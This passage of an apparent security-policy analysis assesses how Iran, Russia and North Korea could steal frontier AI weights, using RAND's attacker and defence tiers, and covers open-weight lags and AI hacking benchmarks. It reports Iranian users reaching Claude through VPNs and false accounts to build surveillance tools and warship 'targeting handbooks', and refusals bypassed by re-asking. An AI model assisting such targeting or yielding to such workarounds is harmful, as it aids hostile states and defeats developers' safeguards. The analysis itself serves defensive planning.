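Sabotage could also make theft easier. AWS urged its Bahrain customers to move to other regions. An AI developer among them would have to copy its weights out in a hurry, perhaps while relaxing its limits on outgoing data. The developer might also leave damaged drives in a burnt building, though encryption would protect the weights on them if the keys were stored elsewhere. There is no mention of any such theft in coverage of the strikes.

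RAND gave low scores to seizing a data centre by force mainly because attackers would fear retaliation, but that fear is much weaker in a country already under attack. Even so, to steal weights this way, Iran would have to land troops and hold the building long enough to remove the right machines, which is much harder than sending a drone.

Iran may also be able to disrupt a data centre by hacking it. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, describes suspected Iranian attacks on American water treatment systems and on refrigeration at military grocery stores. In October, hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. Data centres depend on industrial cooling too, though operators may protect it better than supermarkets do. The security company Recorded Future thinks the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers, or an affiliate, was probably behind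 two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. The company has not independently tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks.

### What Iran wants from AI models

Iran is not publicly known to have broken into a frontier AI developer, though an unreported break-in is possible. The announcements of the Mabna charges name no such company, and Sabin, writing in December 2026, mentions AI companies only as providers of tools that Iranian hackers use.

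In the nearest case, US prosecutors charged three engineers in February 2026 with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Confidential data went to several unauthorised places, including Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the three are Iranian nationals and that the secrets concern the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Prosecutors can bring trade secret charges without showing that a foreign government was involved, so the case is weak evidence about the Iranian state.

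Iranian officials have used frontier models without stealing them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, but users there reached it through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and servers abroad, according to The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral*. One account was used to turn public information about US Navy ships into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". Two units tied to Iran's domestic security agencies used 16 accounts, partly to build surveillance tools. Another account was used to make malware harder to detect, according to The Indian Express' *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships*.

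Anthropic banned these accounts. Claude refused to profile people directly but often helped build tools for it. A stolen copy of Claude would remove the obstacles of bans and refusals, but opening new accounts or downloading an open-weight model is far easier.

The Mabna case fits this pattern. Its customers wanted foreign research they could not easily get, and one of the websites sold them access through other people's accounts. The closest equivalent in AI would be a market in stolen Claude accounts.

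The security company Claroty told Sabin that AI had reproduced six months of its manual research on one maker's refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. A government that can buy such help for a few dollars has less reason to risk a large operation to steal the model, unless developers become much better at blocking that government from using it.

Iran could probably run a stolen model on a small scale, because a one-terabyte model needs only a dozen or so chips, few enough to smuggle past sanctions. This inference is not based on a count of the chips Iran already has. Iran would also have to power and protect the machines during a war.

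### Iran's place on RAND's scale

The public record supports placing Iran at OC3 for theft. The Mabna campaign's effort per victim was closer to OC2, although its total size looks larger than OC3. At least 17 people took part over up to five years, but they divided their effort among about 375 universities and companies. Even if all 17 had worked full time throughout, that would average less than three months of one person's work per victim. The HBO hack, with six people and one target, looks more like OC3.

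Iran's government could presumably find 100 people and $10 million for an OC4 operation against an AI developer. It is much less clear that those people could do what RAND expects of OC4 attackers, such as using many zero-days or placing a trained candidate in a sensitive job.

The evidence for this estimate is thin and comes mainly from one campaign, and prosecutors date the university thefts only up to December 2017. The wartime cases are more recent, but many attributions are tentative and most attacks aimed at disruption. Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) links suspected Iran-aligned groups to the compromise of the FBI director's personal email, but that is weak evidence of how they would fare against a hardened network.

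A developer might conclude that it can disregard Iran. SL3 defences, built to stop crime syndicates, should stop another Mabna campaign. Iran's hackers are busy with a war, and its officials can already use frontier models. The Defense Science Board's classification of Iran as a regional power also supports this view.

However, public cases probably understate Iran's ability. Mabna was a contractor that hired freelancers, and the Revolutionary Guard may keep better hackers for more important work. Iran can also buy tools it cannot build. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Sabin that Iranian hackers were now at "a different level", though he was discussing a period of attacks on infrastructure.

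Investigators found the SolarWinds intrusion even though the SVR hides its best work. If Iran had carried out several thefts of that quality, at least one would probably have come to light by now, so secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Iran and Russia. A stronger reason to doubt Iran's record as a guide to its current ability is that the record largely ends in 2017, and Iranian hackers can now use AI to learn an unfamiliar system in an afternoon.

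A developer with SL3 defences can therefore reasonably expect to stop the kind of theft Iran is known for, but it has little basis for promising to stop a determined Iranian operation. If it runs its models in the Gulf, it cannot disregard the threat from Iran.

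## One tier for all states, several tiers, or none

Hackers from all three countries have broken in using other people's logins. They differed much more in what they did next. Russia's SVR got from a test account to Microsoft's source code, while outsiders caught North Korea's Axios attack within an hour, and Iran's Mabna hackers mostly took whatever each password gave them access to. The similar break-ins suggest treating all states alike, but what followed suggests a separate tier for Russia.

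### The same defences against every state

A developer would build most of the same defences against Iran as against China. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes every measure from SL1 to SL3. Keeping few copies of the weights and limiting how fast data can leave will hinder thieves whoever they work for. A company still at SL2 can put off ranking the states, because its next few security projects are the same however they rank.

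This settles the order of the work but not how much of it to do. Once the company reaches SL3, it has to decide whether to pay for isolated storage and specialised hardware, based on which attackers it expects.

Supporters of a single tier can also point out that defenders often don't know which state is attacking them. The US government, for example, didn't name a culprit in its alert on the Axios attack. A developer can't wait until it has identified the attacker to set up defences against that state.

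But a developer chooses its defences before an attack, using estimates of what each state could do, so it doesn't need attribution to make that choice. Attribution matters more afterwards, when outsiders want to check a promise. A company that had promised to stop Iran but not China could blame any theft on China, and perhaps nobody could prove otherwise. Promises about the size of an operation are easier to check, because investigators can often work out how much skill and effort a theft took without learning who ordered it. If the thieves needed only a guessed password and a badly configured server, a company that claimed SL4 did not meet it, whichever government was behind the theft.

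The third argument is that public cases make states look weaker than they are. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which the public learned only from a 2013 press report that RAND cites. RAND also cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the security rules for those industries don't reliably keep foreign states out. A developer that judged Iran by the Mabna case alone could therefore badly underestimate it.

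But secrecy also hides Chinese and Russian operations. If it hides about the same share of each country's operations, every country is stronger than it looks and the ranking stays the same. If the best operations are the best hidden, the gap in capability between Russia and Iran is even larger than the public record suggests. Either way, secrecy is a good reason to add a margin of safety to each estimate, but a weaker reason to give every state the same estimate.

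### The step from SL4 to SL5

RAND grouped criminal gangs with insiders because defending against them costs about the same, and states can be grouped the same way. Iran and North Korea fit fairly easily into one tier, since the largest operation either is likely to mount against one developer is OC4, and SL4 is the defence against both. Russia and China could each mount an OC5 operation, and defending against that would take SL5, which is a different kind of project. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of SL5, because RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build it.

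The cost test therefore supports dividing states into two groups at most. It gives a developer no reason to plan for Iran separately from North Korea, or for Russia separately from China.

North Korea is hard to place because it might be able to fund an OC5 operation by giving up much of its other hacking. That seems unlikely for a government that relies on its hackers for income, but a developer can't rule it out. It is safer to define the two groups by operation, separating routine state operations from top-priority ones. North Korea would then usually belong in the first group but could move to the second without a rewrite of the standard.

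Distinguishing between Russia and Iran affects what a company can honestly claim about its security, even if it doesn't change what the company buys. While SL5 is unavailable, the company can reach SL4 at most, whichever state it fears. At SL4, it could claim to stop most Iranian operations but not a top-priority Russian one. If the model were dangerous enough, that gap would be a reason to ask for government help or to delay training it.

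Another objection is that underrating a state is a worse mistake than overrating it. A developer that underrates Iran may permanently lose control of a model, whereas overrating Iran wastes money and time. This favours placing a state whose tier is uncertain in the higher one. But if the developer does this too readily, every state ends up in the top tier, and it is back to a single tier that it can't afford to defend against.

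### Many weak attempts or a few strong ones

The number of attempts can matter as much as their quality. In an invented example, three weaker states each make five attempts to steal a model, with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, while a single stronger state makes three attempts, with a 20 percent chance per attempt.

The chance of at least one theft is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. For the weaker states, the chance that all 15 attempts fail is 0.95^15, or about 0.46, so the chance of a theft is about 54 percent. For the stronger state, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.8^3, or about 0.51, so the chance of a theft is about 49 percent.

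| Invented case | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weaker states | 15 | 5% | 54% |
| One stronger state | 3 | 20% | 49% |
| Three weaker states, after better defences | 15 | 2% | 26% |

In the first case, the weaker states are the larger danger, even though each of their attempts is a quarter as likely to work. They are also cheaper to defend against. With all four states attacking, the chance of at least one theft is 76 percent. Defences that cut the weaker states' chance of success per attempt from 5 to 2 percent lower the total to 62 percent. Halving the stronger state's chance per attempt would lower it only to 66 percent, probably at far greater expense. A developer with these numbers should buy the mid-priced defences against the weaker states first.

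The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they rarely are, because every attacker faces the same company with the same weak spots. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the developer has a flaw that the weaker states could use, and a 50 percent chance that any one attempt finds it if it exists. Each attempt still has a 5 percent chance of success. But if the flaw exists, at least one of 15 attempts will almost certainly find it, and if it doesn't, all 15 will fail. The chance of a theft is therefore about 10 percent, not the 54 percent calculated for independent attempts.

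The stronger state can use more kinds of flaw. If there is a 40 percent chance that the developer has one of these flaws, and again a 50 percent chance that an attempt finds it, each attempt still has a 20 percent chance of success. Three attempts now have a 35 percent chance of producing a theft. This makes the stronger state more than three times as dangerous as the other three together, although no state's chance per attempt has changed.

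Real attacks probably fall somewhere between the two versions. Attempts are fairly independent when they go through different employees and suppliers, but not when they target the same old login page. Attempts can also affect each other. A company that catches one group may fix the weakness before a second group tries it, and a group that succeeds may sell its access to others.

Expert estimates are too coarse to show which row of the table is closest to the truth. On RAND's scale, 2, 5 and 20 percent would all get a 1.

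### Leaving states out

Developers that exclude states can argue that they have no affordable way to stop a targeted operation today, and that admitting this is more honest than making a vague promise. SL4 would change how their data centres work, and a company that waited for it might fall behind competitors that didn't.

The argument is a sound reason not to make a promise, but it does not justify failing to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the top two levels of protection for their know-how to start planning the slowest parts now, including buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if the full system is years away. Protecting weights requires many of the same things. An exclusion is therefore much easier to defend if the company lists such projects and states what would end the exclusion, since otherwise it could keep the exclusion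 in place indefinitely.

The other argument for excluding states is that a stolen model would add little to what they can already do. Anthropic relied on this in 2025, when it had a threshold for biological weapons but none for hacking. This is harder to argue for hacking now that OpenAI's Astra can build a working attack on a widely used browser, which very few state programs could be confident of doing.

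A model that adds little to Russia's abilities might add a great deal to Iran's. To justify excluding all states, a developer would therefore have to show that the model is of little use to the state with the most to gain, which for many tasks will be one of the weaker ones. This will become harder to show as models improve, so an exclusion that was reasonable for one model may not be reasonable for the next.

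### Stolen methods and a shortage of chips

A country with few chips seems to have more use for stolen weights than for stolen research methods. If so, developers should guard their weights against all states but could guard their methods mainly against China.

This holds for methods of training a new model from scratch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe cheaper methods. Some improve a model after its main training, and others make a finished model run faster or give better answers. A small team could apply these fairly cheaply and easily to a model that anyone can download. An Iranian laboratory with a few dozen chips could not use a method for training a frontier model, but it might benefit a good deal from a method for tuning an open-weight one.

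Methods that save hardware would be especially useful to such a country. One public method stores each weight with half as many bits, usually with little loss of quality. A one-terabyte model would then fit on seven 80-gigabyte chips instead of 13. Nobody has to steal that method, but a developer may well have better ones that it keeps secret.

Weights are worth more to Iran and North Korea than methods are, because an open-weight model tuned with stolen methods would probably remain behind the best closed models. But the difference is smaller than it first appears, and a short recipe is easier to steal than weights. A developer that protects its methods only against China would leave the cheapest and most portable methods exposed to everyone else. No public case shows Iran or North Korea using a stolen AI method, so this argument is based on what they could do.

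### Open-weight models and the motive to steal

The motive to steal a model depends on how much better it is than the open-weight models anyone can download, because the thief gains only that difference.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

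*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 separate tasks and on simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its findings on such models, includes an October measurement of the newer GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

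| Measurement in 2026 | What it tested | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

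AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure gives less support to that trend, though it comes from different tests, so it isn't directly comparable.

The four-month estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

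Epoch AI also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so a comparison of released models can't show how far ahead the unreleased ones are. A thief inside a developer's network might be able to steal an unreleased model.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether models could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target's machine, for an average of 20 flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was then new, achieved it for none. A state that stole one of the best closed models in July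 2026 would therefore have gained an ability that Kimi K3 did not show in this test.

The stolen model's lead over open-weight models also shrinks during the theft. At one megabit per second, a thief needs about three months to copy a terabyte. If open-weight models catch up four months after a closed model's release, and the copying starts on release day, the thief has about a month's lead left when the copying finishes. A three-terabyte model would take nine months at that speed, longer than any lag in the table. A developer that can't keep a state out may still be able to slow the copying enough to make the stolen model hardly worth having. Slowing the copying works less well if the thief finds the model before its release.

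A cheap open-weight model a few months behind would be good enough for much of what Iranian and North Korean users have done with Claude. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The safeguards were hardly an obstacle, as DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

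Users with only ordinary graphics cards are limited more by their hardware than by lack of access to weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards matched frontier performance within a year. Someone with such cards could run a free model as capable as last year's best, but couldn't run a stolen frontier model.

Open-weight models therefore remove most of the motive to steal weights for a state that wants a general assistant, but a state that wants to write new attacks, as North Korea might, still has much of that motive. For Russia, the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones matters less than being able to use a strong model without Anthropic or OpenAI watching. An open-weight model already allows that, though its quality is somewhat lower.

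### AI hacking ability and the weaker programs

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that makes use of it. Epoch AI collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. People who can write exploits are scarce, so a model that writes them could help Iran or North Korea more than it helps Russia.

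Open-weight models can already do some of this work. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix, users usually don't receive the update until later. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The zero-day prices RAND cites start at $10,000. The Firefox flaws weren't zero-days, because the maker knew about them and had written the fix, but attackers could still exploit them against users who hadn't received it.

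At $1,000 per attack, the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for ten attacks and the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation would pay for a thousand, although suitable fixes would probably run out first. This could matter for the tiers because access to large numbers of zero-days is one of the clearest differences between OC3 and OC4. A steady supply of nearly new exploits at this price would give a weaker program some of the same advantage.

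Results on complete attacks are more mixed. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on the same 32-step network that AISI had used, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

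A frontier AI developer's network should not be weakly defended. The simulation had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the goal. Even Astra, a stronger model than any of these, did not break into fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so a state relying on open weights would also be using a weaker model.

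AI also supplies only part of what RAND expects at OC4. A model can write exploits and phishing emails, but it can't tap a cable abroad or get a trained researcher hired in person. A criminal gang with an excellent model would still lack these abilities, whereas a government already employs intelligence officers and protects its hackers from arrest. If technical skill is the main thing keeping Iran below OC4, AI fills that gap. This is an inference, since the tests measured models and not state programs, but it is a good reason to expect AI to help weaker states more than it helps gangs of similar skill.

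Defenders benefit as well. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. An AI developer has the longest preparation time because it can test its own network with models that nobody outside the company has. It loses some of that advantage if a hostile state uses false accounts to access its service, as Russian and Iranian users have done with Claude.

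Based on the 2026 evidence, AI probably lifts Iran and North Korea close to OC4 in ordinary hacking against ordinary companies. Nobody has shown that it does so against a well-defended developer. Russia and China can use the same tools, so the ranking of the four countries may not change. Even so, a developer at SL3 should be less confident than it was in 2024 that an attack by Iran or North Korea would fail.

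### Passing stolen weights to another state

Any account of states trading stolen weights is speculation, because there is no publicly confirmed theft. The possibility still deserves some thought, because if one state transferred weights to another, judging each country by its own hackers would no longer work.

A stolen weight file is easy to share because the thief keeps its own copy and the recipient needs only enough chips to use it, not a factory or trained crew. A country with good hackers and few chips could trade with one that has plenty of chips but weaker hackers. North Korea is the most obvious seller among the three because it needs money. Russia could afford to give a model away as a favour, and China has the most computing power to run or improve one it received.

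A buyer, such as a government with money and chips, could also pay North Korean hackers in advance to steal a model. The operation might then have a larger budget than North Korea would give it, and a tier based on North Korea's own priorities would be too low.

Such deals may be uncommon, because a state that shares a model gives up an advantage over the recipient, which might leak the model or use it against the supplier. Once a second government knows about the theft, the developer is also more likely to hear of it and close the route used to steal the model. A stolen model's price would also fall quickly. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a buyer who spent two months checking and installing the files would lose roughly 30 to 50 percent of the lead it had paid for.

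If states could easily pass stolen models to each other, the case for a single tier would be much stronger. A developer would gain little from stopping Iran if Russia could steal the same model and hand it over. The developer would have to plan for the most capable thief in any group of friendly governments and for the most harmful use any of them could make of the model. If transfers are rare, it makes sense to keep judging each state separately. A developer can prepare for both cases by first asking who could steal the model, then who would want it.

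### The three states compared

The table's capability column refers to operations against a single AI developer. Its last column rates the evidence about each state's hacking in general.

| State | Capability | Motive | Use of the weights | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | OC4 as routine; OC5 plausible for a top priority | Political and military intelligence, now mostly about Ukraine; no known campaign to steal weights | Spying and hacking by a few hundred users; too few chips to compete with China in AI | Strong: two major intrusions with government attributions and detailed accounts from victims |
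| North Korea | OC3 in known attacks on technology companies; could probably pay for OC4; unusually good at getting its workers hired | Money first, then weapons technology | Finding flaws to steal cryptocurrency; ransom or sale | Good on methods, from separate company investigations; weak on budget, from one defector |
| Iran | OC3 in known thefts; OC4 possible but not shown | Foreign research, surveillance and wartime disruption | Surveillance tools and hacking on a small scale | Weak: mainly one campaign, known from criminal charges, with university thefts that end in 2017 |
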